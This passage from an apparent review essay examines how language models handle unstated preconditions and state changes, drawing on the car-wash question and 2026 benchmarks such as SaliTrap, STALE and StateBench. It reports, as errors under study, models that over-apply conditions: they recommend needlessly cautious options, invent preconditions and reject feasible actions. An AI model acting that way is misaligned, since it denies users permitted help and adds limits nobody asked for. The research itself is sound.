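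Waymo left both explanations open when its cars entered closed freeway lanes. In April and May 2026, the cars drove past closure signs in Phoenix and between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The June repair addressed both, but Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, but three cars entered closed lanes a few days later. The company then stopped all freeway trips. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. Rivers also cites Waymo's claim that its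 cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which is compatible with the system being very good in ordinary traffic but brittle in unusual situations.

Experiments can separate the explanations more cleanly than accident reports can. Researchers with access to the training data can count how often a condition appears and check whether errors increase as it becomes rarer, among questions of similar difficulty. They can also add examples and see what changes. Kamath and colleagues trained a model further on about 26,000 examples. When 39% of these involved counting, its score on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. This suggests a gap in the data, but the two versions' scores differed by only about 19 pictures out of 507, and the extra practice could also have taught the model to use an ability it already had.

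Another test gives the chatbot no new information. Researchers ask it why the dried-out boat leaks. If it can't explain, it lacks the knowledge, and more data might help. If it can explain but still plans the rowing trip without a warning, researchers can repeat the request with a neutral reminder to check that the equipment is fit for use. If the warning appears only after the reminder, that would mean the chatbot had the knowledge but didn't use it.

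## The case that learned models hide the problems, tested on unstated conditions

If learned models hide the frame and qualification problems, a chatbot may be able to explain why dry boats leak but still plan a rowing trip after a dry summer without warning about leaks. The claim that they hide these problems rests on a contrast with rule bases. Anyone can look up a program's rule for crossing a river and check whether it includes a condition about leaks, though the search may take a long time in a knowledge base the size of Cyc. A language model has no such rule to look up, so if its plan doesn't mention a leak, the reader can't tell whether the model considered the possibility. A warning is also hard to interpret, because the model may have inferred a leak from the dry summer, or it may add a safety warning to every plan that involves a boat.

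Researchers can still learn more by changing the condition and checking whether the answer changes. Much of the 2026 work on this started from a question about washing a car.

### A car wash 50 metres away

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking. His post about this drew 943 comments on Hacker News, some of them about the frame problem (Jo, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026). The company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *The Model Says Walk*, 2026).

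The question is mainly an example of the qualification problem. Suppose a designer had written this law:

at(p, car-wash, s) → clean(car, result(wash(p, car), s))

Walking to the car wash is a good plan under this law. The law lacks the condition that the car must be at the car wash too, which people leave unstated because it is obvious. The frame problem plays a smaller part, since seeing why the plan fails also requires knowing that walking does not move the car.

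This is an easy case of the qualification problem because the absence of the car, unlike a potato in the tail pipe, is the first obstacle anyone would mention. A model that recommends walking has missed that obvious condition. A model could recommend driving and still miss rarer conditions.

### How distance competes with the condition

Li and colleagues argued that even the correct answer is ambiguous. A model may recommend driving because the car has to be there, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. To tell these apart, they suggested asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that considers whether the car has to be there should recommend walking, while a model with a fixed preference will still recommend driving.

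They began with seven models whose weights are public, which allowed them to compute the probability of each answer directly. The score they used was:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking over driving. The score was computed at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, for a trip to a car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. It should fall with distance for the coffee shop, but it should be negative at every distance for the car wash, because driving there is always right.

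The car-wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score. The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 in every model. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with a petrol station and a tyre shop. The unstated condition lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount without flattening it.

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favoured walking over driving by about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and 134 to 1 for the car wash (log-odds of 8.4 and 4.9). The need to bring the car cut the odds by a factor of 33, but the model still strongly favoured walking. Among the distances tested, it first preferred driving to the car wash at two kilometres.

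A program that uses circumscription cannot conclude that people can cross in a leaky boat, however short the crossing. In these models, the leak is one of several factors, and a short distance can outweigh it.

Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the car-wash question. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, preferred driving in all six. It would have passed an ordinary test, but its car-wash score also fell with distance. It answered correctly because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small effect from the unstated condition was enough to make it prefer driving.

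Li and colleagues measured the probability of an immediate answer, with no text generated first, so the curves may understate how well models do when they write out their reasoning. The unstated condition also determines the answer more often in other settings. When a cheaper business couldn't provide the service the user needed, five of six models preferred the right business at every price difference tested.

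### Five hundred everyday questions

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts and put them to 14 models, ten times each. In 142 of the prompts, a tempting feature such as a short distance or a low price conflicts with an unstated condition. The conditions are of five kinds:

| Kind of condition | Example of how it fails |
|---|---|
| Presence | The car is not at the car wash |
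| Capability | A person on foot can't carry a sofa |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre |
| Scope | The petrol station doesn't repair tyres |
| Procedure | The shop is closed |

On average, the models answered 84.2% of these 142 prompts correctly. They averaged only 61.5% on presence conditions, compared with 82% to 93% on the other kinds. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 60%. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest overall score of the 14 models and got only 32% of the presence prompts right, so its correct preference for driving in every wording of the car-wash question was a very poor guide to how it would do on similar questions.

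People have little reason to write that a car must be at the car wash, so reporting bias could help explain why presence conditions are so hard for models, as the relocate claim would predict. But a model could also infer this condition from what people do write about car washes.

Accuracy also rose as the tempting feature became weaker, from 70% to 76% to 84% in 19 scenarios that came in three versions. The condition was the same in each version, but the rise doesn't establish that the models took it into account all along. One of the weaker versions puts the car wash two miles away, and a model that relied only on the distance would recommend driving there too.

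### Measuring selectivity

Li and colleagues' most careful test consists of 100 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair offer the same two options. In the first, the better option is the one that takes an unstated condition into account, as driving does in the car-wash question. The second has a small edit that removes the condition, which makes the other option better. In one pair, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp". The easier option is then better than the more cautious one, because a lamp, unlike a couch, is light enough to carry.

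Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the cautious option when the condition holds, and p_R the probability that it does so after the edit. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

Suppose a model answers each version seven times, choosing the cautious option all seven times for the couch and three times for the lamp. Its selectivity on this pair is 7/7 − 3/7, or about 0.57, where 1 is perfect. A model that always chose the cautious option would be right about the couch every time, but its selectivity would be 0, the same as that of a model that never chose it.

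Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of them agreed on the better option. Ten models then answered each version seven times. These are some of the results:

| Who answered | Cautious option when the condition holds | Cautious option when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
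| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to score higher than the human raters, and its lead is well within the margin of error. The human score is also somewhat too high, because the same raters had helped choose the questions. If Li and colleagues had asked only the versions in which the condition holds, Claude Opus 4.6 would have come first with a perfect score, but it came fourth on selectivity.

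### Missed and over-applied conditions

The pairs distinguish two opposite errors. A model misses a condition if it ignores one that holds, as when it recommends walking to the car wash to get a car washed. It over-applies a condition if it acts on one that doesn't hold, as when it recommends the option meant for a couch to a user who has only a lamp. Under the logicians' default, a driver should neither search the tail pipe for potatoes every morning, which over-applies a condition, nor ignore a potato in plain view, which misses one.

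All ten models over-applied conditions more often than they missed them. Claude Opus 4.6 missed none, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the cautious option in both versions. Over-application was about equally common for all five kinds of condition, but the conditions the models missed were mostly about presence. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of the samples where a presence condition held, compared with all of the samples where another kind did. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving less than half the time on average.

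The best models rarely made even this mistake, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every presence question correctly. Li and colleagues caution that the fame of the car-wash question may have helped, since developers could have trained later models on discussions of it. If so, more examples fixed the problem, as the relocate claim would predict. Such training is a weaker explanation of how models avoid over-application, because a model can learn from those discussions to recommend driving without learning when not to.

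Both errors also occur when models have to infer what a user wants. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave models planning problems that left out some of a person's goals. In the blocks world, Qwen3.5-27B identified 44% of the missing goals, and a quarter of its answers included goals the person didn't have. None of the models asked the person a question, but the prompt had asked them for an answer.

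### Why listing the preconditions did not help

Li and colleagues tested an obvious remedy by instructing four models to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be achieved before answering. The instruction did not reliably improve any model's selectivity.

GPT-5.4's results are the most informative. Without the instruction, it missed the condition in 8.4% of samples, and adding the instruction reduced this by only 0.4 percentage points. All of the original misses were on presence questions, so the model must still have missed most of those conditions when explicitly told to look for them. Over-application rose by 4.9 points, and selectivity fell.

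When a model lists preconditions, it may omit the important one, just as McCarthy's designer might. It may also list a condition that the situation already satisfies and then treat it as an obstacle. For example, after writing "you need a way to transport the item", it may recommend a vehicle for the lamp.

Another instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, made the second kind of failure much worse. DeepSeek R1's selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 because the model began to answer as if the missing resource were a real obstacle. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model in the main analysis gave an improvement that remained significant after statistical correction. In that case, asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.04.

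On the earlier set of 500 prompts, instructing the models to list preconditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts from 66% to 75%. Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51% to 58% overall, but fell from 67% to 57% on the prompts where a condition held, which were the ones the instruction was supposed to help with. The two tests differ in questions, format and grading, so Li and colleagues could not say which difference produced the conflicting results for GPT-5.4.

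Models can over-apply conditions when grading, too. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark answers using notes that described the condition each scenario tested. When the condition had been removed, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong because the notes still mentioned it. With notes that gave only the question and the correct answer, it made no mistakes.

### Tasks that cannot succeed

When a model chooses between walking and driving, one of the options is right. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which the model has to reject the task. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 impossible requests, surrounded by numbers that could prompt the model to calculate an answer.

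In one test question, a user has to move 300 kilograms of sand using a funnel that must stay open at the bottom. Each trip can carry up to eight kilograms and costs eight yuan. The user asks how many trips are needed and how much they cost in total. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would fall out through the bottom of the funnel.

The model passes only if it promptly points out the problem and declines to produce the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight scored below 30%. The models did worse as the request included more irrelevant figures.

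These percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that they do. They built the benchmark by giving draft requests to four strong models and keeping the requests that caused failures. If a model found the hidden problem too easily, another model rewrote the request to hide it better. All four models were also among the 12 they later evaluated, so the benchmark may be especially hard for those four.

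### Knowledge that returns when the question changes

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. They collected cases in which four models had noticed the problem but carried on with the task, then asked the models about the impossible step without the surrounding story. The models gave a sound answer in 90% to 97% of these cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the framing of a task suppresses knowledge that the models have.

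This is weaker evidence than it seems. The models had already mentioned the problem in their original answers, and the new question named the impossible step, which a planner has to identify unaided. The cases in which a model never detected a problem would have been a better test, but Wu and colleagues left them out of this experiment.

Another of their experiments included those cases. They put a short reminder before every request in the benchmark, telling the model to check whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic requirements. The reminder didn't identify the problem, but it raised the pass rate of GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, from 26% to 57%, and that of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 13% to 43%. A pass requires a correct explanation of what is wrong, so on at least roughly 30% of the requests, each model had knowledge that it didn't use properly without the reminder.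 This is the result we would expect for the rowing trip if learned models hide the problems.

The reminder is less convincing as a remedy. Every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so the benchmark can't measure how often the reminder would make a model object to a feasible task. For example, a builder using a bucket instead of a funnel might get an unnecessary warning about sand. Li and colleagues' results give good reason to worry about this, since some of their prompts made models more cautious whether or not caution was needed.

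### DeepSeek V4 Pro's two results

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on Li and colleagues' pairs, but avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap, the third-lowest score. This is partly because SaliTrap counts it as a failure when a model notices a problem but does the task anyway, which DeepSeek V4 Pro did on 33% of the requests.

If these cases counted as successes, its score would rise to about 48%, but it would still rank eighth of the 12 models. GLM-5.1 would rank first with 71%, because it noticed the problem early in 71% of the requests, though it refused in only 27%. (Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time after recognising a trap, but their calculation leaves out the cases in which it recognised the trap and refused.) A model can evidently notice a condition without acting on it, so rankings can change greatly depending on which of the two they measure.

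The rest of the gap probably comes from the form of the questions. Li and colleagues gave the models two options, one of which was right, so the models only had to compare them. SaliTrap doesn't offer options to compare, and its requests contain six distracting numbers on average. The model has to come up with the objection itself and then disappoint the user. Selecting difficult items also lowers the scores. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

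### One question in two prompts

Jo studied the original car-wash question in more detail, with the distance changed to 100 metres. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in all 20 attempts when given only the question. It succeeded in 17 of 20 when prompted to go through the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order.

Giving the model more facts helped much less. When the prompt stated that the user was at home and that her car was parked in the driveway, the model succeeded in only six of 20 attempts, so missing information about the car's location does not explain the failures. Jo found that the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful answers to the structured prompt, and as getting the person there in the three failures. Once the model had written that the car must get there, it predicted its conclusion from text that included those words.

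When the model failed on the bare question, Jo also asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model then corrected itself in 95% of cases. The follow-up question almost gives the answer away, but a model without the relevant knowledge could not have corrected itself.

The improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the same four steps gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a perfect score in 100 attempts. Jo then tested the steps inside the prompt of a working product, a job interview assistant. The prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, and the score dropped to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another, in 20 attempts each.

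Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. In one answer, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, and then correctly stated that the user had to drive the car there. A user who read only the first line would have got the wrong advice.

Adding unrelated instructions to a language model's prompt can, without warning, have much the same effect as deleting a precondition from a rule. In a rule base, adding advice about interview style would leave the preconditions of the rule about car washes intact. A developer who tested the short prompt and found no errors would have had no reason to expect any in the long one.

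Jo's experiments cover only one question, one family of models and one long prompt. The correct answer was always to drive, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving everywhere would have scored just as well. The way the successful answers described the task makes it less likely that this happened. Jo did not test the gift-card version.

### The newest models

Models have improved since these experiments. Li and colleagues collected the answers to their pairs in July 2026, and neither they nor Wu and colleagues tested the leading models at the end of the year. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of 18 models, including some of those leading models, using 544 prompts that most people find easy. Some involve counting objects in a picture or naming the colours of certain letters in a neon sign.

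The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. But Kelly and colleagues were more interested in consistency, so their stricter score requires a model to be right across four closely related questions and repeated tries. The same five models averaged 86% on this score. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%.

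Kelly and colleagues chose their starting questions from those that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the remaining errors come from a set of known weak points. The scores are good evidence that the best models now handle most such questions, and that a model can get one question right but still get a slight variation of it wrong.

These results are only indirect evidence about unstated conditions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and only 16 of the 544 prompts test commonsense and physical reasoning. Unlike Li and colleagues' pairs, the families test whether a model's answers stay correct when the details change, so a habitually cautious model could pass if caution was right in every variant. The exam therefore doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra still over-applies conditions.

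### Do people do any better?

One reply is that people make such mistakes too, so it would be unfair to call only the models brittle. The human raters in Li and colleagues' study missed 3.5% of the conditions and over-applied 9.8%. The best model did about as well. The questions also favoured the raters, because Li and colleagues kept only those on which most raters agreed.

The newest models already do better than people on some simple tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tested people and models on where things are in a scene after a movement. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer, people were right 87% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94%. The models' lead was larger on questions about whether something is within a certain distance. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different selections of questions. People also did worse when the movement changed the answer,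 getting 68.5% right compared with 84% when it didn't. When the changed answer was about depth order, all their wrong answers had been right before the movement, so they had in effect relied on the law of inertia where it didn't hold.

The reply is a good defence of the models' usefulness, because it makes little sense to reject a model for being imperfect if people overlook conditions about as often. But it doesn't support the claim that learning dissolves the qualification problem, since human mistakes are evidence that the problem affects people too. It also doesn't answer the claim that learned models hide the problems. A friend who recommends driving doesn't reveal whether she thought about the car either, but that claim compares models with rule bases, whose conditions anyone can read.

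Even at equal error rates, mistakes are easier to catch when they don't overlap. For 91% of the *FlowBench* questions that two people answered, at least one of them was right, so a second opinion would often have exposed a mistake. In SaliTrap, all 12 models failed the same 207 requests, 18% of the total. Wu and colleagues chose requests that made models fail, so the overlap is probably smaller in everyday use. But if someone checks one model's plan by asking another, both may miss the same condition.

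## Whether language models track what an action changes and what it leaves alone

Answering the car-wash question requires inferring only that the car stays at home when its owner walks away. Longer tasks require hundreds of inferences about what stays the same, which brings back the frame problem in its original sense. Nobody has to write frame axioms for a language model, but the model can still be wrong about which facts an action has changed.

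### A text that keeps its old sentences

STRIPS deleted outdated facts from its database, but a language model usually works from a text that only grows, so sentences that have become false remain in its input.

Suppose a text gives the positions of a cup, a spoon and a book, and then adds that someone moves the cup from Box 1 to Box 3:

| Earlier sentence | After the move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
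| The cup is in Box 1 | False | Someone moved the cup |
| The book is in Box 2 | True | Nobody moved the book |
| The spoon is in the cup | True | Nobody took the spoon out |
| The spoon is in Box 1 | False | The spoon moved with the cup |

Relying on the latest sentence about each thing gives the right answer in the first three rows. This simple rule includes the law of inertia, because the latest sentence about the book is the original one. The rule fails for the spoon's box, because the spoon moved as an indirect effect and no later sentence mentions it.

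Even this simple rule can be hard to follow. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that in standard attention every earlier entry is part of every computation, so overwritten values compete with current ones. Training can teach a model to give an old entry very little weight, but the entry is still there. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested this by giving the model a stream of updates to categories such as "visual art" and then asking for the current value of each. Telling the model to forget the earlier values of a particular category made the interference worse.

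*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models on 46 categories whose values changed repeatedly. On average, the models reported a category's latest value correctly 94% of the time when each category had taken three values, but only 3% of the time when each had taken 300. More than half of the errors were earlier values of the right category, and the models almost never invented a value. After 300 assignments, OpenAI's o1 could still report the first value of every category, but it ranked 35th at reporting the latest. Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well at both.

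The leading models of late 2026 seem to have largely overcome this weakness. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, which tests models on up to 64,000 changes to as many as 16 variables. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 did well when each change simply replaced an old value with a new one. StateBench has fewer variables than Chattaraj and Raj's test has categories, so the results aren't directly comparable.

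*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that large enough models track entities in natural narratives more accurately than people do, and that the ability appears in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Both people and models did worse as the situations became more complicated. These results are the best evidence that learning has dissolved the original frame problem, at least for direct effects that the text states.

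### How a model finds the current state

A model may answer correctly without keeping an up-to-date picture of the world. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal workings of three open models from 2023 and 2024. Each prompt described the contents of seven boxes, listed some changes, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

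Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a fact from a model's internal numbers. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last word could tell whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. Probes for the location of every object in the text stayed below 30%. Evidently, the model collected the relevant sentences only when the last sentence named a box, rather than updating all seven boxes as it read.

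This resembles McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy, since the model does no work on boxes that nobody asks about. But it handled removal badly. When it read "Remove the jar from Box 2", it attached a kind of tag to the jar, which made the model less likely to mention a jar in any box. This shortcut gave correct answers on the standard test because no two of its boxes held the same kind of object.

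Tang and colleagues therefore wrote texts in which the shortcut should fail, and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out:

| What the text does | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3, then asks about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Removes a pill from Box 0 when Box 3 also has a pill, then asks about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Removes a peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0, then asks about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

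An instruction to remove a hat that isn't there might confuse a person too, so the test with two pills is fairer. Its failures are a clear case of the frame problem, because an action on one box changed the model's answer about another. When the researchers cancelled the tag, the missing object came back in 59% to 74% of the failures with hats and pills.

This is strong evidence that learned models hide the problem. The models passed the usual test by using a rule that no designer would have written, and the test did not reveal it. But a hidden problem can still be inspected, since researchers found the tag, predicted new errors from it and partly repaired them. Newer models may work differently, and the larger of these two already made far fewer mistakes, especially with the peach.

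### Swaps and the limit on fixed depth

Collecting the relevant sentences at the end works well when each sentence gives an object's new position, but less well for swaps. "Swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 2" does not specify what is in either box, so the result depends on what earlier steps left in them.

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' written reasoning differed between moves that can be added up and swaps. If a person moves forward five places, forward three and back two, a model can add those three numbers in any order. Models handled such moves fairly logically, and adding more people to the problem didn't make the models less accurate. After swaps, the models that struggled failed to update the positions coherently.

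Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small transformers to give the order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a series. They found that the models combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on through their layers, with no sign of working through the series one step at a time. Each round of combining doubles the number of rearrangements covered, so seven rounds cover 128.

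Some of the models also used a shortcut. Every rearrangement can be made by a series of swaps, and knowing whether the number of swaps is odd or even rules out half of the possible orders. These models worked out whether the number was odd or even first and then the exact order, and they did less well on long sequences. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. With either method, accuracy was nearly perfect up to about the length of the training sequences and then dropped steeply.

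Theory also limits what a transformer can do here. The argument assumes three things about the transformer:

1. It has a fixed number of layers, however long the input is.
2. It stores each number with at most on the order of log n bits of precision, where n is the length of the input.
3. It answers immediately, without writing out any intermediate steps.

Such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve these problems using gates that turn on when enough of their inputs are on. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, whose circuits can get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists conjecture that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰. If so, no transformer that meets the three conditions can track five objects correctly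 through sequences of every length.

The result does not rule out a transformer that handles every sequence up to some large length. The limit also does not apply if the model is allowed to write out enough steps. It can write down the new order after each swap and continue from there, so it never has to work out a long chain of changes at once.

In practice, the leading models still failed on long sequences. On StateBench, the four models that did well with simple replacements fell to chance accuracy with swaps once the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. They also fell to chance on changes such as "add 5 to x". The theorem cannot fully explain these failures, because an idealised transformer that meets the three conditions can track such additions if values wrap round at a maximum, as they do in StateBench. The four models were also reasoning models, which can write out steps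 before they answer.

One likely reason is that mistakes last longer. If a model replaces a value wrongly, the next replacement corrects it, but a mistake in a swap or an addition makes every later result that depends on it wrong. Even rare mistakes therefore add up over thousands of swaps. An ordinary program can apply the same swaps without error, so a language model that can write and run code can easily avoid these mistakes when the changes are as explicit as they are in StateBench.

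### Testing models on the logicians' own problems

Other researchers have tested models on the toy worlds logicians used to study the frame problem. In *ActionReasoningBench*, Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) took eight such worlds from planning competitions, including the blocks world, and asked questions about sequences of up to 19 actions. When asked to list the facts about a particular object, GPT-4o was right 88% of the time after one action and 67% after 19.

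The models that Handa and colleagues tested lost track of facts that no action could change, such as which places are connected, more often as the action sequences got longer. The models' accuracy on the direct effects of actions stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that the models overlooked the unchanging facts because no action description mentioned them.

Indirect effects were much harder. Handa and colleagues added rules such as "blocks are stable when clear and on the table", so that moving one block could make another stable. When the models had to list the facts themselves, GPT-4o got none of these questions right and o1-preview got 7 out of 38 (18.4%), though with so few questions that percentage is a rough estimate. Handa and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the original, public worlds and ignored the new rules. If that is right, the failure supports the claim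 that learning moves the problem into the training data.

### Updating the state one action at a time

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tried to improve results like these by having the model keep something like a database. Their method has three steps:

1. The model extracts the initial state, the list of actions and the question from the text.
2. For each action, a separate call gives the model the current state and a description of the world's rules. The model checks that the action is possible and writes out the complete new state.
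3. The model compares the final state with the question and answers it.

People still have to write down the rules, including each action's preconditions and effects, but they can do so in ordinary English.

Wu and Liu tested the method on three benchmarks. On TRAC, which uses the blocks world and at most five actions, it raised the scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 to 100% on all three tasks. GPT-4o had already scored 89% to 97% without it. On ACPBench, where the models also started high, the results were mixed. For example, GPT-4o's score for judging plans rose from 40% to 60% in one world and fell from 90% to 70% in another.

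ActionReasoningBench left more room for improvement. These are averages over seven of its worlds, on questions with true-or-false answers:

| Model | Effects of an action, asked directly | Effects, with ProRAC | Complete state, asked directly | Complete state, with ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 95% | 76% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 97% | 75% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 67% | 68% | 69% |

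While checking the answers, Wu and Liu found many labelling errors in the benchmark. They corrected the ones they noticed but could not check every question. The older scores are therefore less reliable than they look.

The method helped the two stronger models considerably, but a model that writes out the whole state after every action must copy each unchanged fact every time. With 100 facts and 19 actions, that is nearly 1,900 facts to copy. Thielscher raised the same objection to successor state axioms. The worst results came from a world called Visitall, where the initial state lists every connection between places. There, ProRAC lowered GPT-4o's score on the complete state from 80% to 53%. Wu and Liu blame the long description, which consists largely of facts that never change.

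### Frame, ramification and qualification errors

Wu and Liu sorted the models' mistakes by the classical problems they resembled. In frame errors, the model changed the state of an object that the action did not affect. They also counted as frame errors cases in which an object that should have changed stayed the same, though these are better described as missed effects. In a typical ramification error, someone took a block off another and put it on the table. The model recorded that the moved block was clear, but not that the block underneath had become clear too.

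In the qualification errors, a model either did not recognise that an action's preconditions were satisfied, or added preconditions of its own and rejected an action that was possible. GPT-4o-mini added preconditions most often.

These mistakes differ from McCarthy's qualification problem because the list of preconditions in these toy worlds was complete, and the model had it in the prompt. Inventing another precondition is over-applying a condition, like recommending a vehicle to carry a lamp. It suggests that models sometimes apply expectations from ordinary life, where lists of preconditions are never complete, even when they have a complete list.

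All three models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do today. The distinction between direct and indirect effects is still relevant, as tests of longer conversations show.

### Memories that a later event makes false

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants notice when something they learned about a user is no longer true. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks for advice about a leg broken while playing basketball. The user never says that they have stopped cycling, but an assistant that then plans the week's commute should not recommend the bicycle. The broken leg is a direct change, and the end of the cycling is an indirect effect, like the movement of the spoon.

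The benchmark has 400 such cases, set in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. Each case has three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, another wrongly assumes that it does, and the third asks for help that depends on the current situation, such as a commuting plan. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best score was 55.2%.

Some of the cases are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to infer that the user has moved, though the user might be on holiday. Even so, Chao and colleagues found that systems often retrieved the new information and then failed to act on it. This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that learning has dissolved the frame problem, and it fits the claim that learned models hide it.

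### Changing a fact in the weights

The knowledge in a model's weights goes out of date too. Researchers have developed ways to edit a single fact by adjusting some of the weights. If they edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also place the tower in Italy, but its answers about the tower's height and the location of the Louvre should stay the same. Editing therefore raises both the frame problem and the ramification problem inside the network.

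The changes that spread from an edit are called ripple effects. The first large test of them, RippleEdits, contained about 5,000 edits. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that changed the weights got fewer than half of the related facts right. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

Results from 2026 are still uneven. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied 100 of these edits to several models. Every model scored 100% on preservation, which measures whether adding an item to a list, such as a new sibling, leaves the other items unchanged. Scores were lower on whether unrelated facts about the edited subject survive, such as the height of the tower. Versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 scored 41% to 65% on this measure, and models of a newer type, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, scored 51% to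 73%. These figures include only edits that took hold, as few as 18 in some conditions, so small differences between models mean little.

Removing knowledge causes similar damage. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods of making a model forget hazardous biology. All eight also made the model worse at related topics, with the largest losses close to the target. For example, removing virology might also harm answers about allergies. The pattern was nearly the same in four models, which suggests that it comes from the methods. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) found that edits can also affect facts far from the intended subject, and that overlap between the model's internal representations of two facts helps predict where the damage will occur.

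STRIPS could leave most facts alone because it stored each one separately. A neural network uses the same weights for many facts, so editing them to change one fact risks changing others, and the frame problem is far from solved for such edits. Developers can avoid editing the weights by putting new facts in the prompt, but the model must then identify which of its older information the new facts replace.

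### Agents that act on outdated information

Agents also have difficulty when the world changes and nobody tells them. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) built office tasks in which a value changed after the agent had seen it but before the agent used it. In one task, the location of a clinic session changed while the agent was booking the appointment. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts when the booking page did not show the change. A reminder to check, with a link to the original record, raised this to 2 of 16. When the page showed the new location, the model succeeded in 15 of 16.

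The first result is not unreasonable by itself. The agent applied the law of inertia, and people also book appointments without checking whether the clinic has moved. The second is more worrying because the agent rarely completed the task correctly even with a reminder and a link.

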